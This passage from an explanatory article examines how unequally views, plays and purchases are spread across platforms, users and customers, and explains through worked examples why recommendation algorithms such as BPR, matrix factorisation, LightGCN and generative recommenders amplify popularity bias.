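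A lognormal fits Kuaishou better. The three shares imply fairly stable values of σ (the standard deviation of the logarithm of views), at 3.0, 3.3 and 3.0. On Bilibili the values are 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8, so the top of its curve is thinner than a lognormal fitted to the rest would predict. All six values are above the 2.0 that Sinha and Pan found for Yahoo groups, the most unequal of the data sets they fitted with a lognormal.

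Several factors could explain the difference between the platforms. Kuaishou's data set is 53 times as large, and as Taleb and Douady showed, top shares tend to be higher in larger samples from the same heavy-tailed distribution. A view also means something different on each platform. Kuaishou plays recommended videos one after another, so a view often means only that the app showed the video, while on a site like Bilibili people usually click first. About 90% of the videos people watch on Kuaishou come from algorithmic recommendations. Its curve is therefore close to a distribution of exposure and is weak evidence of what people would have picked for themselves.

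Kuaishou has more videos at both extremes of popularity than Bilibili. In their first week, 36% of Kuaishou's videos got ten views or fewer, compared with 16% of Bilibili's. About 7,000 Kuaishou videos passed 5 million views in that week, compared with 38 on Bilibili. The data leave out videos that nobody watched in their first week, so the Gini coefficients for all uploads would be higher.

Views were extremely unequal among videos, but the most-viewed videos did not always come from the same creators. View counts for one creator's videos varied more on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, and creators whose videos usually ranked in the lower half had a better chance of reaching the top 5% there. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore consider Kuaishou fairer to creators, although they can have a better chance of a hit while total views remain very unequal.

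### Random samples of YouTube

YouTube does not publish a list of its videos, and searching by keyword or following recommendations mostly turns up popular ones. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) sampled videos by guessing their 11-character identifiers. Each valid guess is a random draw from all public videos. YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization in these identifiers, so one query can test many at once.

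Even so, it took about 18 trillion guesses to find 10,016 videos, according to RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy*. There are about 18 quintillion possible identifiers, and one in 1.87 billion guesses found a video, so YouTube had about 10 billion public videos at the end of 2022.

IntoTheMinds' *Research reveals YouTube's most secret stats* reports a median of 35 views and a mean of 5,868 for the videos in this sample. If views follow a lognormal distribution, the mean divided by the median equals e to the power σ²/2, so σ is the square root of 2 × ln(5,868/35), or 3.2. The median and σ determine the whole distribution, so the lognormal can be tested against other statistics from the sample.

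| | Lognormal with σ = 3.2 | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with fewer than 100 views | 63% | 65% |
| Videos with fewer than 1,000 views | 85% | 87% |
| Videos with more than 10,000 views | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Share of views held by those videos | 92% | 94% |
| Share held by the 16 most-viewed videos | 60% | more than half |

The last row of the sample column comes from *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), a summary by the research team at the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure. The lognormal fits the sample closely for a curve with two adjustable numbers, but no lognormal can account for the 4.9% of videos with no views.

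A random sample describes the tail much better than the head. Each of the 10,016 videos in this one represents about a million on YouTube, so the chance that it includes any of the site's 10,000 most-watched videos is about 1%. The biggest hits, which account for a good part of all viewing, are almost certainly missing, so the sample's average of 5,868 views per video is probably too low. Another sample could give a very different average, because sixteen videos account for more than half of the views in this one.

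The research firm Omdia put the number of YouTube videos at 29 billion at the end of 2025, with 9% of viewing time going to the least-watched 99%, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). The top 1% therefore had 91% of viewing time, whereas the lognormal above would give them only 81% of views. The missing hits could account for part of the difference. So could Omdia's use of time instead of views, because a long video that people watch to the end counts for more than a short one.

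Most YouTube uploads already drew few views in 2009, when Slate followed a batch of videos and found that 66% had 50 views or fewer. TechSpot's *YouTube by the numbers* reports that the median video had 41 views by mid-2024, when random sampling put the platform at 14.8 billion videos.

The research team now runs a public dashboard that shows where a given view count ranks among YouTube videos. A video with 150 views is in the 68th percentile, meaning that about two thirds of YouTube's videos have fewer views. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes the dashboard and a sister project for TikTok. The dashboard's sampling method, which is faster than the original one, works because YouTube's search engine indexes the part of a video's identifier before a hyphen. Zheng and colleagues warn that the samples are getting harder to update because YouTube increasingly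 blocks automated queries, which they attribute partly to companies that scrape videos to train AI models.

Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025) compared the sample with X and, according to Zheng and colleagues, found attention on X "to be significantly more imbalanced than YouTube". Edelson and her co-authors wanted to compare more platforms but knew of no other published random samples.

### TikTok through five kinds of sample

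A TikTok video's identifier includes the second it was posted, so researchers can find videos from a chosen second by trying values for the remaining digits. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026) used this method to collect more than 99% of the posts from a full hour, about 5 million videos, and from one minute of every hour in a day. The most common view count was around 100. In a power law the smallest value is the most common, so this peak rules out a power law for the whole distribution, though not for its upper end. The peak may occur because TikTok shows most new videos to a small initial audience.

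The data in *#TulsaFlop* (2020), a study of a TikTok campaign around a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, are older and were collected less systematically. The top 1% of videos had 76% of all plays, and the top 10% had 93%. The formula gives an exponent of 1.06 for the first figure and 1.03 for the second. The exponent also falls between these two points on the Chinese platforms, but by more.

By contrast, a recent study found the 80/20 rule on TikTok. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *SILC*, wanted to know which videos a delivery network should store close to viewers. They paid 100 TikTok users to donate their viewing histories, which contained 3.9 million different videos, and retrieved the total play counts of 2.65 million of them. About 20% of these videos had 80% of the plays.

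The collection consists entirely of videos that TikTok had shown to at least one of the 100 people. A video with a million viewers is much more likely to turn up in somebody's history than one with ten, so the unpopular videos are largely missing. An invented platform with 1,000 videos shows how much this can matter:

- Ten videos have 100,000 views each, 90 have 1,000 and 900 have 10. The top 1%, ten videos, holds 91% of the views.
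- The donated histories contain all the videos in the two upper groups, but only 100 of the 900 at the bottom, which leaves 200 videos.
- The top 1% is now two videos, with 18% of the views.

The measured concentration depends on which items are counted, even when people's viewing or listening stays the same. If one counts only the 2.87 million Luminate tracks with at least 100,000 streams, the tracks with a million or more make up 19% of that group and hold between 72% and 92% of its streams, a range calculated from the limits of the stream-count tiers. Someone who started from that list could easily report that music follows the 80/20 rule.

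Masood and colleagues also fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 1.62 to their play counts. That exponent is inconsistent with their 80/20 finding, because it would give the top 20% of videos only 54% of the plays. With their minimum of one play, the fitted curve also implies an average of 2.6 plays per video, far too low for videos that TikTok was recommending to many people. The 80/20 finding is a direct count, so it does not depend on the fit, but the exponent should not be used in its place in other calculations.

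The choice of search tool also affects which videos are sampled. *WhichTok?* (2026) ran the same searches, for "fyp" (For You page), "news", "trump" and "vaccine", through two modes of TikTok's official data interface and through Apify, a commercial scraping tool. Apify returned videos with more views and, in most of the searches, more likes and comments. A difference in the popularity of vaccine videos between two studies could therefore come from the tools they used. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the official interface's supposedly random option in which over 55% of the videos dated from Saturdays.

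The most heavily selected samples come from companies that report on their own customers. Net Influencer's *TikTok content volume up nearly 80 percent in early 2026* cites an average of 32,895 views per TikTok post from the analytics firm Metricool. The sample covers accounts whose owners use software to track their performance, and a few hits can pull the average far above the views of a typical post.

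### The denominator and the time window

The top 1% of a large catalogue can contain many items. At 29 billion videos, the top 1% of YouTube is 290 million videos, more than the number of tracks in Luminate's entire catalogue. The top 1% can therefore get 91% of viewing time while people still watch a very wide range of videos. YouTube reports more than 20 million uploads a day, so the top 1% grows by over 200,000 videos daily, and its share can rise even if viewers do not change how they divide their time among the leading videos.

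Zheng and colleagues call the opposite mistake a "denominator problem". Facebook posts by prominent anti-vaccine campaigners reportedly had billions of views, but this doesn't show whether such material is common there, because nobody outside the company knows how much content it hosts or how likely a user is to see a given post.

*TUBE-CENSUS* (Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco, 2026) extracted 106 million YouTube channels from nearly two decades of pages in the Internet Archive. Those channels account for at least 30–36% of all YouTube videos. The archive captured channels with many subscribers far more often than small ones, so the collection is useful for following prominent creators over time but poor for measuring inequality across all channels.

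The length of time a count covers can raise or lower the inequality it shows. Suppose a service has only two songs, and one gets 90% of the plays in the first half of the year while the other gets 90% in the second half. Each half-year looks very unequal, but over the year the songs are level. If the same song led in both halves, the yearly count would still be unequal. Where hits replace one another quickly, as they do on short-video apps, a one-week count will tend to show more inequality than a one-year count.

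Counts since upload, like those in the YouTube samples, are also harder to interpret because they combine videos that have had years to collect views with videos that may have had only days. At 20 million uploads a day, about a quarter of YouTube's 29 billion videos would be less than a year old. The effect varies between groups of videos. In *One Platform, Four Languages*, McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) drew random samples of YouTube videos in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. Hindi had the largest proportion of videos with no views or only one. More than half of the Hindi videos dated from 2023 alone, so some of that difference may reflect how little time they had had to collect views.

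## How unequal users are: heavy buyers, listeners and posters

Researchers can also rank people by how much they buy, listen or post. Marketing researchers have ranked customers this way since the 1960s, mostly with data from panels of households that report their purchases. The usual measure is the share of a brand's sales that comes from the top 20% of its buyers. People who bought nothing during the period studied do not count as buyers.

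### Customers of brands and companies

Kim, Singh and Winer analysed six years of purchases by more than 100,000 US households in 22 categories of packaged goods, such as cigarettes, soft drinks and toilet paper. On average, the top 20% of a brand's buyers accounted for 73% of its sales. In *The Pareto rule in marketing revisited*, McCarthy and Winer (2019) studied 339 publicly traded companies outside packaged goods and found an average share of 67%. The share was 68% for non-subscription businesses and 59% for subscription businesses, probably because subscribers tend to pay similar fees. In their preliminary results, profits were much more concentrated than sales.

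In *Marketing's 60/20 Pareto Law*, Sharp, Romaniuk and Graham (2019) argue that 80/20 is wrong for brands and that the top 20% of buyers usually contribute little more than half of a year's sales. Their earlier average was somewhat higher, at 59%, ranging from 44% for hair conditioner to 68% for dog food. They also point out that Kim and his co-authors found 73% by counting everything sold under one umbrella name as a single brand. The figure for individual brands was 65%.

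In *The Unbearable Lightness of Buying*, Dawes, Graham and colleagues (2021) tracked purchases of 200 brands in ten categories by about 12,400 UK households over five years. They included only households that reported throughout, so that a household leaving the panel would not look like a customer leaving a brand.

| Study | Customers | Period | Share of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and colleagues | Buyers of consumer brands | 1 year | Little more than half |
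| McCarthy and Winer | Customers of 339 companies | 2 years | 67% |
| Dawes and colleagues | Buyers of 200 UK brands | 5 years | About 60% |
| Kim, Singh and Winer | Buyers of US packaged goods | 6 years | 73%, or 65% for individual brands |

None of these averages reaches 80%. They cover periods of one to six years, and the share depends on the length of the period.

### Longer periods, larger shares

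Suppose 20 households buy a brand of coffee every month and 80 others buy it once every two years. Nobody's habits change, but the share of the top 20% of buyers more than quadruples:

| Period | Buyers | Purchases | Share of the top 20% of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | about 23 | about 23 | 20% |
| One year | 60 | 280 | 51% |
| Two years | 100 | 560 | 86% |

In a single month every buyer has bought once, so they are equal. Over a longer period, regular buyers make repeated purchases, while occasional buyers are added with one purchase each.

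The heaviest buyers' share of purchases rises with the length of the period measured. Sharp and Graham report in *The value of Pareto's bottom 80%* that the top 20% of a brand's buyers typically make 40% of purchases in a quarter, a little over 50% in a year and just over 60% in five years. The share is also higher for products that people buy more often. Schmittlein, Cooper and Morrison (1993) found in *Truth in Concentration in the Land of (80/20) Laws* that the top 20% of yoghurt buyers accounted for 49% of sales in a month and 65% in a year, compared with 32% and 50% for ketchup.

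The top 20% of a year's listeners usually account for a larger share of plays than the top 20% of a month's listeners, because the yearly list includes more people who opened the app only once.

### Why heavy buyers get lighter

Romaniuk and Wight (2014), in *The stability and sales contribution of heavy‐buying households*, studied more than 150 brands in 15 categories and found that only about half of a brand's heavy buyers were still heavy buyers a year later. Heavy buyers of a whole category, such as coffee of any brand, were more stable, with 67% still heavy buyers a year later. Sharp and Graham estimate that the buyers who account for 60% of a brand's sales this year will account for about 45% next year.

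It is tempting to conclude that brands are losing their loyal customers. Dawes and colleagues attribute the change mostly to regression to the mean, and they use a model that the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg brought to marketing in 1959. Each household has its own long-run rate of buying, and its purchases in any one year vary randomly around that rate. The rates themselves differ between households according to a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a shape k and a scale a. Three results follow:

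- The share of households that buy nothing in a year is (1 + a)^(−k).
- For a period of T years, a becomes T × a.
- A household that bought n times this year will buy (n + k) × a/(1 + a) times next year, on average.

With k = 0.1 and a = 1.5, about 9% of households buy the brand in a given year. A household that bought it five times this year will buy it about 5.1 × 0.6 = 3.1 times next year, on average. Purchases fall even though habits haven't changed, because many of the households that bought five times were buying more than they usually do. Households that bought nothing this year will average only 0.06 purchases next year, but they are 91% of the population, so they will make 36% of next year's purchases.

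The model's results are close to the real figures. The average brand in the UK data reached 9% of households in a year and 20% in five years, compared with the model's five-year figure of 19%. Households that had not bought the brand the year before contributed between 36% and 39% of each year's sales. Any two of these three figures are enough to set k and a, so the third is a small test of the model.

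The model is less accurate for the lightest buyers. When Dawes and colleagues fitted it to one year of data and projected it over five, it predicted that 32% of a brand's buyers would buy only once, but 46% did.

Whether heavy buyers stay heavy also depends on what they are buying. *Examining Pareto Law across department store shoppers* (Tanusondjaja, Romaniuk and colleagues, 2023) used more than 550 million loyalty-card transactions from an East Asian department store chain and found that between 11% and 74% of heavy buyers stayed heavy, depending on the department. Concentration varied with the measure, as the top 20% of customers brought in 71% of the chain's revenue but made only 52% of its transactions.

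### The reply from loyalty-card data

Sharp and his co-authors conclude that brands should advertise to everyone who buys the category rather than focus on their best customers. Adam Smith and Nick Blair of dunnhumby, a company that analyses loyalty-card data, disagreed in Campaign Asia. They examined 200 million transactions in seven categories by 800,000 regular customers of one UK retailer. The top 20% of a brand's buyers accounted for 69% of spending on it over one year and 76% over five. Small brands depended even more on their heaviest buyers.

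Sharp and Graham object that a single retailer's records miss what people buy elsewhere. Someone who moves house and switches supermarkets looks like a light buyer of every brand, which inflates the share of purchases made by those who stayed, and the error grows over time. Smith and Blair had argued that the comparison within the retailer's shops is fair because it records purchases of all brands in the same way. That does not answer the objection, because the missing purchases distort the ranking of customers as well as brands.

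Heavy buyers matter even on Sharp's figures. If 20% of buyers make 60% of purchases, the average heavy buyer buys six times as much as the average light one. The two sides disagree mainly about how a brand can grow, and shares of current sales cannot settle that. Streaming services and social networks have an advantage over both, since they record everything a user does on the platform, but like the supermarket, they have no record of what the user does on a rival service.

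### Who writes the posts

Posting is much more unequal than shopping. In 2019, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, matched survey answers to respondents' Twitter accounts. Search Engine Journal's *10% of Twitter Users are Creating 80% of Tweets* reported Pew's finding that a tenth of US adult users wrote 80% of that group's tweets. Pew's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021) covered 1,026 accounts over three months, and the most active 25% wrote 97% of the tweets. Only 14% of these users' tweets were original posts, while 49% were retweets and 33% were replies.

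Bestvater (2024) repeated the analysis for Pew in *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, using November 2023 counts of the public videos on 869 accounts. The top 25% of accounts had produced 98% of the videos.

A figure like 98% partly reflects how many people post nothing. Of the TikTok users, 60% had no public videos. If the other 40% had all posted equally, the top 25% of users would still have posted 62.5% of the videos. The gap between 62.5% and 98% comes from differences among those who post, which are also large, since the median poster had six public videos. Marketing shares leave out non-buyers, so they aren't directly comparable with Pew's figures.

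Under the popular 90-9-1 rule of thumb, 90% of an online community only read, 9% contribute a little and 1% create most of the content. Pew's TikTok sample does not fit this rule, because 52% had posted at least once, publicly or privately. But posting may be declining. In a more recent survey of 1,000 Americans, reported by Social Media Today, 55% said they post less than five years ago.

### Who shares false news

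The most extreme concentration appears in studies of links to fake-news websites, which researchers identify from lists of unreliable outlets rather than by checking each article. In *Fake News on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records. Only 16 of these people, about 0.1%, shared nearly 80% of the links to fake-news sites, so a few more or fewer such people in the sample could have changed the figure considerably.

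In *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) checked the result on a far larger panel of 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election. They found that 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the panel, shared 80% of its fake news. These people were more likely than the panel as a whole to be women, older or registered Republicans. Most of their activity appeared to be persistent manual retweeting, not automation. Their posts reached about 5% of the registered voters on the platform.

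These figures cover one rare kind of post that most users never share, so they are not comparable with the figures for all tweets. Both studies also describe Twitter before it became X.

If a recommender uses shares as a signal, the number of shares it counts can be much larger than the number of people sharing. A hundred shares may come from only two people.

### Unequal users without unequal items

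Inequality among users and inequality among items can each exist without the other. Imagine two music services, each with 100 listeners and 100 songs:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| What people play | Everyone plays the same 10 songs once | 20 people play 80 songs each and 80 people play 5 each, spread evenly over the catalogue |
| Share of plays from the top 20% of listeners | 20% | 80% |
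| Share of plays going to the top 20% of songs | 100% | 20% |

Service A has equal listeners and very unequal songs, and service B has the reverse. Inequality among users is easy to confuse with inequality among items. Sharp and colleagues' list of studies of customer shares includes Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester's comparison of online and catalogue sales, but its figure of almost 60% is the share of sales from the top 20% of products, not customers.

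People who posted a lot on Twitter did not necessarily get much attention. In Pew's 2021 sample, the 25% of users who tweeted most wrote an average of 65 tweets a month and received an average of 37 likes and one retweet.

Time also limits how unequal listeners can be. Someone playing three-minute songs around the clock can play 480 a day. If the average listener plays 20, nobody can play more than 24 times the average, so the top 0.1% of listeners can have at most 2.4% of the plays. A song or video has no such limit, because millions of people can play it at once. On Kuaishou, the top 0.1% of videos had more than half of the views.

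### Heavy users in the training data

Matrix factorisation counts the error on every recorded rating equally, so a user with 500 ratings has 25 times the weight of a user with 20. Heavy users therefore have the most influence on the lists of numbers that represent items, which the model uses for everyone.

Suppose listeners on service B rate the songs they play in stars. Heavy listeners rate Harbour 4.5 on average, and light listeners rate it 2.5. Heavy listeners supply four fifths of its ratings, so the fixed term that best fits the data is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.1 stars. If all 100 listeners rated the song, the average would be 2.9. The model's first estimate is therefore 1.6 stars too high for light listeners, and they have only five ratings each, which is little data for correcting the error.

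In the MovieLens data set of about a million ratings, users gave 166 ratings each on average, but the median user gave 96. A quarter of the users gave 44 or fewer, a quarter gave 208 or more, and the most active user gave 2,314. These figures imply that the most active quarter gave at least 47% of the ratings and the least active quarter at most 7%. The imbalance across the whole site was probably greater, because the data set leaves out everyone with fewer than 20 ratings.

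Heavy users have even more influence on systems that count how often two items occur in the same user's history. A user with n items adds n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The median MovieLens user adds 4,560 pairs of films. The most active user has 24 times as many ratings but adds 587 times as many pairs, about 2.7 million.

One remedy is to give every user the same total weight. Covington and colleagues did this in the YouTube system they described in 2016, taking a fixed number of training examples from each user so that a small group of very active viewers would not dominate. They reported that it improved results in live tests. However, a person with 500 plays reveals more about which songs go together than a person with five, and equal weighting loses much of that extra information.

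## Why recommendation algorithms favour popular items

The most popular item is often a service's best guess at what someone will like. In the earlier example with 1,000 listeners, more of them would like Harbour than any other song, so a service that has no other information about them does best by offering it to everyone. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that tuning a system for average accuracy has a similar effect, because the majority's taste counts for most in an average.

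Algorithms often give popular items a much larger share of recommendations than those items have of past interactions. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* that on Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the recorded interactions. Matrix factorisation gave those items more than 99.7% of the places in its recommendation lists, and the top 0.6% of items alone filled more than 63%.

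### Longer vectors for popular songs

The matrix factorisation described earlier learns to reproduce recorded entries. When the log holds only plays, developers often train on pairs of songs instead. For each recorded play, the program draws at random a song that the same listener has not played, and adjusts the numbers so that the played song scores higher. Researchers call this Bayesian personalised ranking, or BPR. If p is the listener's list of numbers, q₁ the played song's and q₂ the unplayed song's, each step makes three changes:

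- q₁ becomes q₁ + s × w × p
- q₂ becomes q₂ − s × w × p
- p becomes p + s × w × (q₁ − q₂)

Here s is the step size, and w is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the played song's score minus the unplayed song's. The correction is therefore larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* that the plus and minus steps do not balance. An item gets a plus step each time a user interacts with it, but the random draws spread the minus steps almost evenly over the catalogue. In their MovieLens data, the average film had about 171 interactions, so each film gets roughly 171 minus steps in one pass through the data. A film with 1,710 viewers therefore gets about ten plus steps for every minus step, while one with 17 viewers gets about one for every ten.

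Two songs and three listeners are enough to show the effect. Ana and Ben have played only Harbour, and Cleo has played only Quarry. Ana's numbers are (1.0, 0.2), Ben's are (0.8, 0.4) and Cleo's are (0.3, 0.9). Both songs start at (0.5, 0.5), so every pair is tied and w is 0.5. With a step size of 0.2, each step adds or subtracts a tenth of the listener's numbers, which stay fixed here for simplicity. Harbour changes by a tenth of Ana + Ben − Cleo, which is (0.15, −0.03), and Quarry changes by the opposite amount.

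| After one pass | Harbour | Quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | (0.65, 0.47) | (0.35, 0.53) |
| Length | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Ana's score | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Ben's score | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Cleo's score | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Cosine with Cleo | 0.81 | 0.97 |

A list of numbers like these is a vector, and its length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The cosine measures how closely two vectors match in direction, and is 1 when they match perfectly. A score is the length of the listener's vector times the length of the song's vector times the cosine between them. The listener's vector is the same for every song, so the ranking depends only on the length of the song's vector and the cosine. Quarry's vector points almost exactly in Cleo's direction, but Harbour's is enough longer that the model now ranks Harbour first for Cleo, the one listener who chose Quarry.

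More training corrects that mistake. After four passes Quarry is narrowly ahead for Cleo, because her wrongly ordered pair produces larger corrections than the pairs the model already gets right. A listener who has played neither song gets no such correction. For someone with the numbers (0.6, 0.6), who leans towards neither song, the gap widens from 0.67 for Harbour and 0.53 for Quarry after one pass to 0.79 and 0.41 after four.

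The vectors of popular items also point in similar directions. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, explain that positive training steps pull an item's vector towards the average vector of its users. A popular item has so many users that their average is close to the average of all users, while the average of a niche item's few users can point in any direction. The researchers drew a line from the centre of the least popular 5% of items to the centre of the most popular 5%. In one model trained on MovieLens ratings, an item's position along this line had a 0.99 correlation with its popularity.

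The link between embedding length and popularity is weaker. *Test Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023) reports correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 for two training methods on three data sets. With BPR, popular items also had high cosine similarity to users who had no interest in them, so removing the differences in length would not remove all the bias.

The imbalance in the steps follows directly from the update rule, but whether popular vectors end up longer depends on other settings. Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, trace much of the effect to weight decay, which shrinks all vectors slightly at every step to keep the numbers small. Training works through the data in small batches, and only items in the current batch get a ranking update. If a batch holds 0.1% of the interactions, an item with 10 interactions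 is in it about 1% of the time, and an item with 1,000 interactions 63% of the time. Each ranking update lengthens the vector, so popular items regain the length they lose to weight decay, while rare items do not.

Loveland and colleagues prove this for training methods that compare only the directions of vectors. In their experiments with BPR and one such method, DirectAU, vector length tracked popularity closely under moderate weight decay and only weakly without it. The popularity information was also useful, since DirectAU became less accurate than plain BPR on two data sets when decay was weak. BPR depends less on weight decay because its dot product can store popularity directly, as in the example of Harbour and Quarry.

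### The strongest pattern in the table

A second explanation starts from the whole table of plays by listener and song. A calculation called singular value decomposition breaks any table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns and sorts them by strength. Each pattern gives every listener and every song a weight, and its entry for a listener and a song is the product of their two weights and the pattern's strength.

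In the small table with Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, the strongest pattern nearly reproduces the play counts:

| | Harbour | Comet | Lantern | Orchard | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays, relative to Harbour | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight in the strongest pattern | 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The cosine similarity between the two rows is above 0.99. A model that kept only this pattern would rank the songs in the same order for all four listeners. The differences between their tastes are in the weaker patterns.

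Matrix factorisation can keep only as many patterns as there are numbers in each list, and the best fit keeps the strongest ones. In the small table, the squared strengths add up to 10, the number of plays, and the strongest pattern accounts for 67% of that. Its share rises to 81% in a model with two numbers per list and to 100% in a model with one. Popularity therefore makes up a larger share of the model as the lists get shorter.

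Lin and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of model with three loss functions on three real data sets. In every case, the cosine between the strongest pattern in the predicted scores and item popularity was above 0.98. On MovieLens, models that represented users and items with shorter lists of numbers gave popular items more places in their recommendations. The strongest pattern grew first and the others slowly, so the bias was worst early in training. It was still pronounced at the end unless training ran for very many passes, which takes a lot of computation and can make a model fit noise in the data.

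The measurements are stronger evidence than the proof. Lin and colleagues prove a minimum cosine for popularity that follows a power law, but the simplest form of their guarantee holds only for tail exponents below 0.5. The 80/20 rule corresponds to an exponent of 1.16, a far less unequal distribution. Even at an exponent of 0.5, the guaranteed cosine is only 0.57.

Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, removes the power-law assumption. Let s₁ and s₂ be the squared strengths of the two strongest patterns, and let μ be the sum of the squared play counts divided by the number of listeners. If μ is greater than s₂, then

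cos² ≥ (s₁/μ) × (μ − s₂)/(s₁ − s₂).

In the small table, s₁ is 6.74, s₂ is 1.60 and μ is 26/4 = 6.5, so the cosine must be at least 0.99. The guarantee weakens as μ approaches s₂ and disappears when μ is below s₂. Lyubinin also finds that the alignment can be weaker when popularity is lognormal or has a cut-off at the top, and the platform counts often suggest one of these shapes. If two language communities of equal size never played each other's songs, the table would have two leading patterns of about the same strength, and neither would match popularity across the whole catalogue.

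Short lists of numbers also limit how many rankings a model can produce. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) observe in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* that with one number per list, only two rankings are possible, the popularity ranking and its reverse. With two numbers per list, each pair of songs has its own line through the origin, and the two songs swap order when the listener's vector crosses it. Four songs make six pairs, and six lines divide the plane into 12 sectors, so the model can produce at most 12 of the 24 possible orders.

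For larger catalogues, researchers have proved that a model can produce at most n raised to the smaller of K and 2d different top-K lists from n items, where d is the number of entries in the vector representing each user or item. The evidence that these lists favour popular items comes mainly from experiments on data about films, songs and product reviews. In these, models with short vectors recommended items that were much more popular than those recommended by models with longer ones. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they recommended. Longer vectors did not always reduce the bias, which was lowest on MovieLens at 512 entries in tests that went up to 4,096.

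### Passing messages along links

Graph-based models treat the table as a network that links each listener to every song they have played. LightGCN, a widely used example, builds a listener's vector by adding up the vectors of their songs, and a song's vector by adding up those of its listeners. It repeats this for several rounds, called layers, so Ana's vector also reflects songs played by people who have songs in common with her.

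Before adding a vector, LightGCN divides it by the square root of the product of the listener's and the song's numbers of links. This reduces the advantage of popular songs but does not remove it. Across all listeners in the small table, Harbour's weights add up to 1.28 in one round and Quarry's to 0.71. In general, a song's total weight grows roughly with the square root of its popularity.

Training adds to the effect. In *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) derive that an item's influence on the vectors it can reach grows with its number of links to the power 1.5, so an item with 100 times as many links has 1,000 times the influence. This assumes that the chains of links leading out from different items carry signals of similar average size, which was roughly true in their measurements. On data from Gowalla, a location check-in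 service, adding layers to LightGCN made it more accurate overall but reduced the share of recommendations that went to items outside the most popular 20%.

Extra layers need not favour popular items. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Faruk and colleagues, 2026) gives later layers more weight as part of a correction, because long chains of links also reach items that few people have seen. The effect of extra layers depends on how a model combines them. Weight decay matters less in these graph-based models than in ordinary matrix factorisation. Loveland and colleagues found that LightGCN performed about equally well at different strengths of weight decay, since the messages already carry popularity into the vectors.

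### New items that resemble old hits

A song that nobody has played gives a recommender no plays to learn from. Some systems instead predict a vector for a new item from its text, images or video, using a model trained on the vectors of older items. *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2025) tested three such methods on clothing, electronics and short videos. The methods had learned from older items that certain kinds of content go with high scores for many users, and they gave new items with similar content the same advantage. For example, a new charger whose description resembles a bestseller's could start with a bestseller's scores.

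In one test on electronics, 50 of 12,601 new items filled 27.6% of all places in users' top-20 recommendation lists, while 1,326 new items appeared in no list. The overexposed items were typically close in content to one of the most popular 1% of older products. Many of these new items interested only a handful of users.

Meehan and Pauwels also moved the unusually long and short vectors towards the average length while keeping their directions the same. The top 50 items' share fell from 27.6% to 13.6%, and only six items remained without a place. Because only length changed, this is stronger evidence for its role than a correlation. Ranking accuracy fell by about 5% on electronics and hardly changed on the other two data sets.

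Recommenders do not have to inherit popularity bias. A simpler method, which recommends new items whose content resembles what the user chose before, spread its recommendations more evenly and ranked new electronics slightly more accurately.

### Item codes in generative recommenders

The item codes that generative recommenders produce are often based on the items' descriptions, so similar items share their first codes.

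A code's frequency in the training data is the combined frequency of the items that use it, according to *Preserving Item Semantics for Free* (2026). A code can therefore be common because it covers a few very popular items or many ordinary ones. The average popularity of items sharing a first code varied widely in data from MovieLens and the games shop Steam. It varied less in Amazon data, where the number of items sharing a code also affected the code's frequency.

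*Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how training turns these differences into a bias. At each step, training raises the probability of the correct code and lowers that of every other code. The codes of rarely chosen items are almost never correct, so nearly all their updates lower their probability. When a popular and an unpopular item differ at some step, the popular item's code gets more probability than the data justify. Items often share codes with several popular items, so this can happen at more than one step in a sequence. If the excess is a factor of 1.5 at each of three steps, the popular item's advantage grows by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

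The mathematical argument applies only to models that fit rare items badly, because it leaves out the few updates in which a rare code is the correct one. In a model flexible enough to match the data, those updates would balance the downward pushes, and there would be no excess. Even a perfectly fitted model would favour hits in its lists if it always picked the most probable items, just as a service does when it fills every free slot with its most played song.

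Yin and colleagues tested three leading generative recommenders and found that the most popular 20% of items made up more than 97% of the recommendations. The bias towards popular items persisted when they increased the size of the language model in one recommender from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

*Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) also reports that the model amplified popularity bias at each step, by 246% on average for the most popular group of codes. The amplification was stronger at the second code than at the first. The first code stands for a broad category and later codes for finer distinctions, so the bias was worse where the model had to choose between similar items.

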